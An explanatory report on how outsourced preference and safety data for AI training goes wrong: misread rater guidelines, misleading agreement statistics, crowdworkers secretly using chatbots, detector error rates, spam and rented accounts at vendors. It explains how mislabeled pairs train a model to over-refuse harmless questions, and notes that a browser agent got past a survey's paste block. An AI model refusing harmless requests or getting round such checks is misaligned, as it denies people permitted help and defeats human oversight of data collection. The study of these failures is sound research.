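# Quality failures in outsourced preference and safety data

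## What safety data do AI companies buy, and how is its quality measured?

Preference and safety data are records of human judgment that AI companies use to teach a language model which requests to refuse, which to answer, and how. A model trained only on web text will continue almost any text, helpful or dangerous, so developers train it further on examples that people have written, compared or labelled. AI companies buy much of this data from outside firms, called vendors, which recruit and manage raters (people paid to label, compare or write model responses). Some vendors hire contractors for long projects, while others run open gig platforms where crowdworkers choose small tasks and are paid for each one they complete.

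A record is good if it matches the behavior the buyer's policy calls for in that case, and bad if a model trained on it learns something else. Bad records can occur even when everyone involved works honestly.

### Four products

The best known product is the preference pair. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, usually from models, and marks the better or safer one, which becomes the "chosen" response. The other becomes the "rejected" response. A basic pair records only which response ranked higher, so if both are dangerous, one of them still enters the data as "chosen."

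A harm label is a category (such as self-harm or weapons) or a severity score that a rater assigns to a single response or conversation. Companies use these labels to train filters and to measure how often a model produces harmful responses.

For written model answers, raters compose the response the model should have given, such as a refusal that still points a distressed user to help, and the model learns to imitate it. Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, treats such an answer as a label drawn from an almost unlimited set of possible labels, which makes it harder to check than a ticked box. Liu's evidence is indirect because it concerns image captions. Captions by crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk differed clearly from those by experts under strict quality control. Refusals are also free text, so they are similarly difficult to check.

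Raters write adversarial prompts to try to make a model misbehave, which is called red-teaming. They disguise requests, use role-play or keep asking, and record what worked. Developers use the prompts to test models and to create the other data products, since each harmful response needs a label and a better answer to replace it.

### Who still buys it

Anthropic says that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes this statement from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude 4 in 2025. ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues clauses in company documents, reproduces nearly the same sentence from the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also told Stanford CRFM that its human-generated data comes from internal teams and a variety of vendors that it did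 not name.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that roughly 50,000 people had used its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate fixed answers. The total covers all kinds of feedback, and Anthropic has not said what share concerned safety, but some of the exchanges were red-teaming. When Anthropic searched the conversations for harmful biological content, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.

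Vendors' accounts are also evidence of a growing market for human work. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports, based on financial documents, that the three-year-old vendor Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This revenue again covers all kinds of data, so it is only weak evidence about safety data in particular.

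The supply is also spread across many firms. SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that researches multinational companies, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 data work platforms between them, and that Amazon alone uses 18 (reported in Dias, 2026, *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*). SOMO found one vendor that drew 48% of its profits from a single client. But the buyers keep several contracts and can shop around, which gives them leverage over price and deadlines.

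Language models now supply part of the feedback by judging responses against written rules, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses the sources or purposes of its synthetic data.

### One pair, from guideline to training set

Suppose a company wants its model to stop giving instructions for making poisons. Its policy staff write a guideline that includes the line "prefer the response that does not explain how to produce a toxic substance". One prompt they send out is "Which cleaning products should I never mix?", with two model responses. Response A names bleach and ammonia, explains that mixing them produces a toxic gas, and advises opening a window. Response B declines to discuss toxic gases.

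The vendor turns the guideline into training material and perhaps a qualifying test, then assigns the task to raters, who often know little about its purpose. Dias found that job postings commonly hide the client behind a nickname, and that workers often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they start. Appen, a large vendor, tells workers in its terms not to discuss confidential information in outside chats. A rater who is unsure what "explain how to produce" means may have nobody to ask except the vendor's staff, who did not write that instruction.

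In this invented case, the rater takes the line literally and marks B as safer, although the policy staff meant raters to choose A. A reviewer at the vendor, often a more experienced rater, checks a sample of the work against the same guideline and passes the pair. The vendor may also hide gold items, which are tasks with known answers, among the other tasks to test whether raters are paying attention. A gold item would catch this mistake only if someone had included a safety question that resembles a dangerous one. When the vendor delivers the batch, the company may run an acceptance test to decide whether to use, return or repair the data. If no check catches the mistake, the pair enters the training set with the refusal as the chosen response.

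There are two common ways to train on the pair. One uses a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Training adjusts it until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones, so this pair raises B's score and lowers A's. The company then has its main model write many new responses, scores each one with the reward model, and trains the main model toward the responses that score well. People never see most of these responses. If the training set contains enough pairs like this one, the reward model may come to give higher scores to refusals of household safety questions in general, and the main model will learn to refuse such questions. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

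The other method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has no separate scorer. It compares how likely the language model is to write each response with how likely a frozen copy, made before the training, is to write it. Training then changes the model so that B becomes more likely relative to A. Both methods take the human mark as given, and nothing in the record shows whether the rater misread the guideline.

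### Random error, systematic error and agreement

The harm a wrong label does depends on its cause. An error is random if its probability does not depend on the content being labeled, as when a rater clicks the wrong button once in twenty tasks, whatever the task. Adding raters works well against random error. If three such raters label each item independently and the majority decides, the result is wrong only when at least two make a mistake on the same item. The probability of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single rater.

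Systematic errors are wrong labels that fall in the same direction on the same kind of content. The cleaning-products pair is an example if other raters read the guideline the same way. In that case, a buyer who pays for ten ratings instead of one gets more raters choosing the refusal, and their agreement makes the data look more reliable without correcting the mistake.

Buyers and researchers seldom have the true answer for every item, so they often compare raters with one another. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of items on which raters give the same label. But raters agree on many items by chance, especially when one label is far more common than the other. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters label 100 responses as follows.

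| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: harmful | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Rater A: safe | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 items, so agreement is 90%. Now suppose that each rater had instead handed out the same number of labels blindly. Both would say "harmful" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of items and "safe" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, which makes 74.5% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

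kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters were about 61% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The table shows why the 90% agreement rate overstates their reliability. Most of the agreement came from easy, safe responses, but buyers of safety data care most about the others. Of the 20 responses that at least one rater flagged, both raters flagged only half.

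Kappa also depends on the mix of harmful and safe items, so it is risky to compare vendors by it. Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 responses, and each alone flags 5 of the other 10. If they agree that 45 responses are harmful and 45 are safe, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If harm is rare, and they agree that 1 is harmful and 89 are safe, chance agreement is about 88.7% and kappa is roughly 0.11. A vendor with a modest kappa on a batch where harm is rare may therefore be doing better work than one with a high kappa on an easy, balanced batch. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two raters, are also sensitive to the mix.

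A low agreement score doesn't prove careless work either, since people disagree in good faith about what is harmful. Liu suggests keeping such disagreement in the data. If four of six reviewers call a response toxic, it can be labeled 67% toxic, and a model trained on that label is less likely to become overconfident.

High agreement deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because raters can agree on wrong labels. Suppose that 8 of the 80 responses both raters called safe encourage self-starvation in slang that neither rater knows. Agreement is still 90% and kappa is still 0.61, but the raters have missed almost as many harmful responses as they both caught. Raters tend to make the same mistakes when they share a guideline, a training session or a gap in knowledge, or when they paste the task into the same chatbot. Agreement and kappa measure only consistency, so checking correctness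 requires comparing the labels with answers from outside the group, such as gold items or a fresh reading by the people who wrote the policy. Those answers can also be wrong. If whoever wrote a gold item misread the policy, raters who understood the policy will be marked wrong.

### What outsiders can see

Almost none of this can be checked on the data that companies buy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 disclosure indicators. The average was about 41 points, down from 58 a year earlier on an older set of indicators, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Three of the indicators directly concern purchased human data: its source, the instructions given to the people who made it, and how those people were paid and protected. Anthropic scored zero on all three, and so did OpenAI, according to Stanford CRFM's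 *OpenAI Transparency Report*. OpenAI says that "human trainers" provided some of the data for its o3 model but gives no details about them. Anthropic published rater instructions with its earlier research, but Stanford CRFM gave no credit for them because it was unclear whether Anthropic still used them.

Outsiders therefore rely on four kinds of evidence. Leaked documents, such as a vendor's guidelines or accounts, are the most direct, but each covers one firm or project at one point in time, and they tend to surface when something has gone wrong. Workers' testimony reveals more about daily practice. Dias gathered evidence on Brazilian data workers by contacting them directly and joining the groups where they help each other with tasks, because the training materials were confidential. Workers who talk to reporters may have more complaints than the rest, and workers seldom learn what happens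 to their labels after delivery. Their testimony can establish that a practice exists, but it is poor evidence of how common the practice is.

Anyone can inspect the labels in public datasets, but it can be hard to tell whether a label is wrong without the rater's instructions and reasons. Liu cites a transcript from Anthropic's public red-teaming data in which a user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail and a small model replies with numbered steps. The transcript is rated 1, which Liu reads as "rarely harmful" and counts as an annotation error. Liu may be right, but the steps are muddled, and the rater might have given a low score because nobody could follow them. The dataset dates from 2022, and current private collections may be better or worse.

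Controlled experiments get around the lack of known correct labels. Researchers either hire raters to label items whose answers they already know, or flip a fixed share of labels in a clean dataset and train a model on the result. Only this kind of evidence can isolate a cause, but the experiments differ from commercial practice. The models are often smaller, the raters know less about the product than a long-term contractor would, and the flipped labels are usually random, whereas a misread guideline produces errors in the same direction.

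## How often do workers have a language model do the work?

Many crowdworkers have a language model write answers that a client pays them to write themselves. Estimates range from 8% to 84% of participants, depending mostly on the platform, and none comes from a safety project. The evidence about commercial projects is more limited and consists of leaked documents and what contractors told a reporter.

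### Estimates from open platforms

The first measurement came from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023 they paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words, a task that is tedious for people but easy for ChatGPT. They trained a classifier on summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and on summaries generated by ChatGPT. The classifier attributed 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) to a model at a 50% probability threshold, and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence intervals of the two estimates together run from 20% to 61%. Keystroke records gave the classifier some support, since it labeled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

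*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* appeared in 2025 but uses data from July 2023. The same group, with researchers from Microsoft and Prolific, repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic studies, and gave them no instructions about AI. Three ways of counting the classifier's results gave estimates of AI use between 33% and 35%. In a second round with 720 workers, the estimate was 28% for people who worked without restrictions and 16% for people who were directly asked not to use AI and also could not copy and paste.

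Self-reports give a similar figure. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants reported using a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers surveyed about 800 Prolific users and promised that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. The 34% counts people who had used a model at some point, so the share of answers that a model wrote could be much lower. But some people who use a model don't admit it. In the 720-worker experiment, 31 workers left strong evidence of AI use, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web interface or an impossibly fast finish, and only 11 of them admitted it.

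In the newest figures, the rate of suspected AI use depends heavily on where a client recruits. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using AI. This flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98% on their platform, so a high approval rate did not guard against the problem on Mechanical Turk. Two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were not independent people.

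Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers rather than workers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience. These figures count researchers who noticed the problem at least once, so they don't measure the share of workers who used AI or the share of answers it wrote. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

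### From gig work to safety data

None of these rates comes from safety data. The participants summarized medical papers or gave opinions, whereas many safety raters compare two responses or choose a harm label. All of the studies looked for AI use in written answers, so they don't show how often workers let a model choose for them.

A contractor on a long project also has more to lose than a crowdworker who spends five minutes on a stranger's survey. Reviewers check the contractor's work and there is an income to protect, which probably lowers AI use. But a careful refusal takes longer to write than a survey answer, and models write much better now than in 2023, so contractors may have more reason to use them. Chatbots may also decline some safety work, such as writing an adversarial prompt or discussing a dangerous response. It isn't clear which effects are larger. The rate on a particular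 safety project could be below 8% or well above 30%, so a buyer who wants to know it has to measure it on that project.

### Removals from OpenAI projects

For the 404 Media news article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor described seeing people use AI "all the time" and said using it was the surest way to lose the job. Two of the three said people had lost work for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

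One internal document covers how contractors who review others' work should look for AI use. The signs include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and very quick work. Reviewers should judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They may not run detection tools such as GPTZero, on the grounds that "they are not reliable", and they may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. They should not tell the person why they suspect AI, because that would make it easier to hide.

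Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company's contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Those tools could be compatible with the ban on GPTZero if they record typing and pasting instead of judging the text.

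The account is good evidence that contractors use AI on projects of this kind and that the firms treat it as a serious offense. But the contractors know mainly about people who were caught, some of whom may have been innocent. A fourth contractor described choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one, which damages preference data even when no AI is involved.

What AI use does to the data depends on which part of the task the worker hands over.

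### When a model writes the answer

Text from a language model is more uniform than text from a group of people. In *Prevalence and Prevention*, summaries that the classifier labeled as model-written scored 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity, compared with 27.1% for the rest. Xu and Malkin found the same pattern in opinions. They also asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using AI, 16 chose a scientist, and six of them chose Alan Turing. Only one other participant chose a scientist.

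When workers use a language model to write safety data, a buyer who pays 500 people to write refusals may receive small variations on one refusal. A model trained on them learns fewer ways to turn down a request than the buyer paid for. The problem is worse for adversarial prompts, which are meant to find weaknesses that nobody has thought of, because a chatbot's suggestions are likely to cluster around well-known tricks.

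A pasted refusal also carries the style of the model that wrote it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews earlier research in which refusals range from a short, unexplained "no" to answers that give reasons, suggest alternatives or criticize the request. People generally prefer an explanation and an alternative, but *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an analysis of 3,200 responses, found that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user. If a company's guideline asks for refusals that don't lecture, and raters paste in refusals from a chatbot that does, the company trains its model on the tone it wanted to avoid. Neither paper examined purchased data, so this last point is an inference. A buyer can easily test it by giving the same prompts to a few popular chatbots and comparing their refusals with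 the delivered ones.

### When a model picks the preferred response

A worker who pastes both responses into a chatbot and asks which is safer leaves far less evidence, because the buyer receives only a click. Another model's judgment is then recorded as a human's. If that chatbot tends to treat any mention of toxic gas as dangerous, it will prefer the refusal in the cleaning-products example from the previous section, and so will every rater who relies on it. Because this error is systematic, hiring more raters won't remove it.

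Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that text detectors don't help here. They propose comparing workers with each other while taking a model's own labels into account. As a simplified example, suppose a chatbot labels 100 preference pairs and gets 20 wrong. Two honest raters, each right 90% of the time and making their mistakes independently, agree with each other on about 82 pairs. Two raters who copy the chatbot agree on all 100, so a check based on plain agreement ranks them above the honest ones. But of the 20 pairs the chatbot got wrong, both honest raters contradict it on about 16, and the raters who copy it on none. The buyer can look for this pattern without knowing which pairs those are, by getting the chatbot's answers and checking whether two raters tend to depart from them on the same pairs.

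Zhang, Pang and colleagues give conditions under which their scoring method works and report that it detects low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets. The method needs labels from the models that workers use, or from ones that make similar mistakes. It also cannot easily distinguish careful people from the chatbot when the task is so easy that both give the same answers. Ambiguous requests are therefore the most useful place to look for cheating in safety data.

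A worker can also use a model for only part of a task. Xu and Malkin found that 67% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of other participants, although all the chatbots they tried answered it correctly. They suspect that some participants had a model write the open-ended answers and then clicked through the multiple-choice questions without paying attention. Many preference tasks ask for both a choice and a written reason. A worker who did the same there would submit a careless choice with a fluent justification, which may make a reviewer more likely to accept it.

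### When a model suggests and a person approves

A vendor might build a language model's suggestions into its own interface and keep a person in charge of the final decision as a safeguard. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested what people do with such suggestions. The published version reports 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations, while a preprint of the same work reports 410 people.

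In the main part of the experiment, crowdworkers from Prolific marked which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccines. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without AI suggestions. Others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, either as a plain list, a list labeled as coming from AI, or highlighted options in the interface.

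The majority's choices covered 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked when people saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19 when people saw the plain list of suggestions, which would have changed an analyst's description of that motive from rare to common.

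Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Similarly, if a company checks an automated safety judge against human harm labels that were made with a similar model's suggestions, the judge could look more accurate than it is.

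The annotators were about as attentive with suggestions as without, judging by how often they failed the hidden comprehension questions, and they felt more confident with suggestions. They were no faster, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. A vendor that monitors only speed and attention would probably not notice a problem.

The experiment's themes were open to interpretation, and agreement was low to moderate even before anyone saw a suggestion, so people may have been easier to sway than they would be on a clear safety violation. The experiment also can't show that the suggestions made the labels worse, because some of the themes people added after seeing the suggestions may have been ones they had overlooked.

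### Is the model's work worse?

That second limit leads to a serious objection to treating all AI use as contamination, which is that a model may match the buyer's policy better than a tired or careless person does. In *Prevalence and Prevention*, summaries attributed to a model kept 40% of the essential keywords from the original abstracts, while those attributed to people kept 31%. Earlier research found that keyword retention correlates closely with human ratings of quality. Directly asking workers not to use AI lowered keyword retention by 5.8%. A few researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues also thought that AI help improved fluency and grammar, and two said that crowdsourced data was poor to begin with.

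The objection is strongest for tasks with a fairly definite answer, such as whether a response names a dosage, and weaker for contested judgments. Keeping the keywords of a medical abstract requires the worker to be faithful to a text they can see, whereas a buyer often pays for a harm judgment to learn what people think. Answers that are good individually can also form a poor batch if they are too similar, which becomes noticeable only after reading many of them.

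Even a buyer who cares only about accuracy has reason to object to raters secretly using chatbots. AI companies already collect judgments from models, but they choose the model, give it the full policy and know which records it produced. A rater may use an older model and paste in the two responses without the policy. The company pays a human price for the result and may then treat it as independent confirmation of its own model's judgments.

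### What a detector can and cannot settle

A detector might catch 80% of AI-written submissions and wrongly flag 5% of human-written ones. How far a buyer can trust its flags depends on how common AI use is.

| | 30% of submissions use AI | 5% of submissions use AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written submissions | 300 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 40 |
| Honest submissions | 700 | 950 |
| Wrongly flagged, on average | 35 | 47.5 |
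| Share of flags that hit honest workers | 13% | 54% |
| AI-written share of what remains unflagged | 8% | 1% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When AI use is rare, most submissions are honest, and the 5% of those that the detector wrongly flags outnumber the AI-written ones it catches. A vendor that removes everyone it flags would then dismiss more honest workers than dishonest ones. The proportion of dismissed workers who are honest would rise as the vendor got better at deterring AI use.

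The same detector is much more useful for estimating how much AI-written text a batch contains. If *p* is the true share, the share of flagged submissions is

flagged = 0.80 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

so *p* = (flagged − 0.05) / 0.75. In the first column the detector flags 27.5% of the batch, which gives 30%, and in the second it flags 8.75%, which gives 5%. A buyer can use this to decide whether to accept a delivery or question the vendor, without accusing any particular person. One of the three estimates in *Prevalence and Prevention* applies this kind of correction.

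A buyer can estimate AI use from a detector's flags only if they know its error rates on the kind of text in the batch, and those rates vary a lot. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked four OpenAI models whether survey answers were AI-written. On answers from 2021, before ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged an average of 6%, ranging from 1% to 14% across surveys, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 42%. If 30% of the answers in a batch were AI-written and a detector with GPT-4's error rate caught 80% of them, more than half of its flags would still fall on honest workers. Newer models may do better, but these results explain why a firm might forbid its reviewers to rely on such tools.

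Detectors built for one task can be more accurate than general-purpose ones. The classifier that Veselovsky and colleagues trained on summaries of the same abstracts was 97% to 99% accurate on test examples, while GPTZero detected only 6 of 10 summaries that ChatGPT had written. The test examples were unedited, so the classifier may be less accurate when workers reword a summary before submitting it.

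The other signs reviewers use are also inconsistent. In *Prevalence and Prevention*, people who admitted using AI took about 22% less time than the others. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people who read the answers in that survey accepted 11 participants whose pasting pointed to AI use as human. Records of copying and pasting seem to be the best single clue, but people who draft their own answers in a word processor may also paste them in.

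Combining clues helps, as the advice to OpenAI's reviewers implies. Suppose a vendor acts only when two detectors, each as good as the one in the table, both flag a submission. With 5% AI use and independent errors, the vendor would catch 32 of the 50 AI-written submissions and wrongly flag two or three honest ones, so only about 7% of flags would be mistaken. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because someone who writes formal, polished English may look suspicious by several measures. Reviewers also don't disclose their reasons, so that person has little chance to contest the flag.

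### Discouraging AI use

Preventing AI use may be better than detecting it afterwards, but the effects so far are modest. The 720-worker experiment reported by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested nine combinations of measures. A direct request not to use AI lowered estimated use from 28% to 24%, as did blocking copy and paste. Doing both lowered it to 16%. Asking people to summarize "in your own words" had no clear effect. In Xu and Malkin's survey on Prolific, the number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none when participants were asked to work without AI and promised to do so. This is encouraging but could be due to chance.

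Browser agents, AI systems that can operate a web page without a person pasting anything, may soon make some of these measures obsolete. Xu and Malkin tried three commercial agents on their survey in February 2026. Gemini's agent refused every time. Claude's often completed the ordinary version and got past the block on pasting, but it refused in all 30 runs when the survey asked for answers from real people. Perplexity's completed 7 of 30 runs when given the same request. The agents that finished a survey nearly always disclosed that they were AI when a question asked. The agents' developers built in this restraint, and a worker who writes a more careful prompt or uses a different agent may not encounter it.

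Blocking paste also removes the best evidence of AI use, and it may not lead to better answers. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27% of participants may still have used AI. Another 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy.

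## How do spam and account fraud enter annotation projects?

Spam and fraud get into annotation projects mainly through recruitment. A vendor that needs thousands of raters quickly can't vet each one closely, and it often pays only for completed tasks. People can therefore earn money by submitting nonsense, clicking without reading or letting someone else use their account. The evidence comes from leaked documents about one program, an undercover investigation and anonymous workers. Little of it concerns safety data, and none of it measures how common these practices are.

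### The Bulba Experts program

The best-documented case is Bulba Experts, a program in which Scale AI, a large vendor, supplied human data for Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported on the program using internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 and interviews with people who had worked on it. Landymore summarizes the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

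Google's projects called for experts, often with advanced degrees. According to the documents, contributors flooded the program with spam, which meant "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". This definition covers honest but wrong answers to physics questions as well as random words, so the documents may make deliberate cheating look more common than it was.

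The spam came from independent contractors who worked through Remotasks and Outlier, two platforms that Scale owns. A former contributor told Inc. that many people lacked the degrees the work called for. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved submissions, said that nobody verified degrees or ran background checks. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a former contributor in the Inc. article as saying, "They had no authentication at the beginning." The queue manager also recalled that the team that assigned contributors once sent over 800 spammers, who spammed all of the tasks.

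Former contractors said that Scale paid for much of this work because it had too few people to catch everyone who submitted it. Some of the spammers it caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Scale tried to keep out spammers by country, with memos and guidelines that called for staff to refuse or remove contributors from places including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban also shuts out honest contributors, and spammers can get around it with a VPN. Supervisors were also advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector.

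A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The claim about safeguards is compatible with most of what the contractors said, since they described work submitted to Scale rather than work delivered to customers. HackerNoon quotes project logs about "transparently shoddy work that managed to evade detection", so at least one check had failed, but a later one could have caught the work before delivery.

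The documents don't show how much spam Google received, or whether any of it reached a trained model. Landymore wonders whether the spam might help explain the errors in Google's AI-generated search summaries, but there is no evidence of a connection.

### The market in accounts

Contributors who lose an account, or who live in a country where they can't get a good one, may be able to use someone else's. For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch investigated the trade in accounts by joining Facebook and WhatsApp groups under false names. To open an account on a platform such as Outlier, a person enters a name, address and phone number, provides identity and tax documents, and sets up a way to receive payment. The process is largely automated. Once the platform approves the account, it is "ready to task", and anyone with the password can try to use it for work.

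Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real or fake accounts on Outlier and other platforms, including Prolific. Facebook removed about 40 of the groups for breaking its policies.

Buyers usually also need a residential proxy, because platforms recognize and block the internet addresses of well-known VPN services. The proxy sends the worker's traffic through an ordinary home connection, so someone in Nairobi appears to be at home in Madrid.

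AlgorithmWatch's reporters first posed as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan phone number, who claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day for work, asked for their personal details and began to open an Outlier account through a Spanish proxy. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document, so the test doesn't show whether the account would have passed the identity check.

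The reporters also tried to buy an account that the seller said paid $35 an hour. They paid him $70 and then another $30, refused when he asked for $50 more, and never received the account. Some sellers are evidently swindling would-be workers, so the number of advertisements overstates how many usable accounts are for sale.

Renting seems to work better. When the reporters posed as a Romanian account holder offering 40% of the account's earnings to whoever did the work, six people from Kenya got in touch. One said the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%, and showed the reporters the account. Another sent images from an Italian account, including the address of the proxy he used. A third said he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These people were advertising their services and may have exaggerated, but the images suggest that at least two had done what they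 described.

The trade in accounts exists because Outlier pays according to where an account is registered. Cook reports in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* that the platform advertised up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines and up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania. The $180 rate is for physicians, so it is a poor guide to how pay differs for the same job. But if the $35-an-hour account was real, a worker who received 40% would earn $14 an hour, nearly twice the top Tagalog rate, and the owner would keep $21 an hour without doing any of the work. By contrast, a man in India who offered the reporters access to his Outlier account for $25 had few takers because Indian rates are low.

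The same split is much less attractive on an ordinary account. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British worker who started at $15 an hour, and 40% of that is $6. Account sharing therefore pays best on specialist projects, where the qualifications of the person doing the work matter most.

Closing a platform in one country can also create customers for account sellers. Remotasks withdrew from Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, which left experienced workers without their usual way to find this work. AlgorithmWatch suggests this may be why so many of the workers it met were Kenyan.

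Some annotation accounts are rented, and others are shared by family members without any criminal intent. In both cases, the buyer no longer knows who made the judgments. A "Spanish" view of what is offensive may come from someone who has never been to Spain, and a chemist's account may be used by someone who has never studied chemistry. The data from a rented account can still be good. The person doing the work may be more experienced than the person who passed the test, and has good reason to be careful because poor work can get the account suspended.

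Account sharing also makes majority voting less effective at correcting random errors. If one person controls all three accounts that label an item and gives the same answer each time, the majority is wrong as often as that person is, and the buyer sees perfect agreement.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It appears to have tightened its checks since the Bulba period. *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reports that workers must submit identity documents and face videos, and that some complain of repeated checks. The privacy group noyb argues that this breaks European rules on biometric data. Scale calls the claims unfounded and says it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud, according to The Straits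 Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

### Why bad work pays

If a task pays $5 and takes an honest worker 20 minutes, that worker earns $15 an hour. A spammer who spends two minutes on each task can submit 30 in an hour, worth $150 if the vendor accepts them all. If the vendor rejects 80% of them, the spammer still makes $30 an hour, twice as much as the honest worker. The honest worker earns more only if the vendor rejects over 90% of the spam.

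For workers who depend on the platform, the threat of losing their account probably makes up for a lower rejection rate. But a banned spammer can buy another account. AlgorithmWatch's seller first asked for $70, which a spammer making $30 an hour would recover in less than two and a half hours.

Honest workers often have more to lose from enforcement than fraudulent ones. Outlier's terms, as Cook reports them, allow it to withhold some or all of a worker's earnings when it decides the worker has broken the rules, and to close an account without notice for any reason. One worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they earned roughly $20 to $30 for about three days of comparing pairs of model responses, but that Outlier then suspended the account for an unexplained policy breach and paid nothing. The worker may have broken a rule without knowing it, or may have left something out of the story.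 But TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets in which Scale listed some workers as cheating or low quality and others as banned by mistake.

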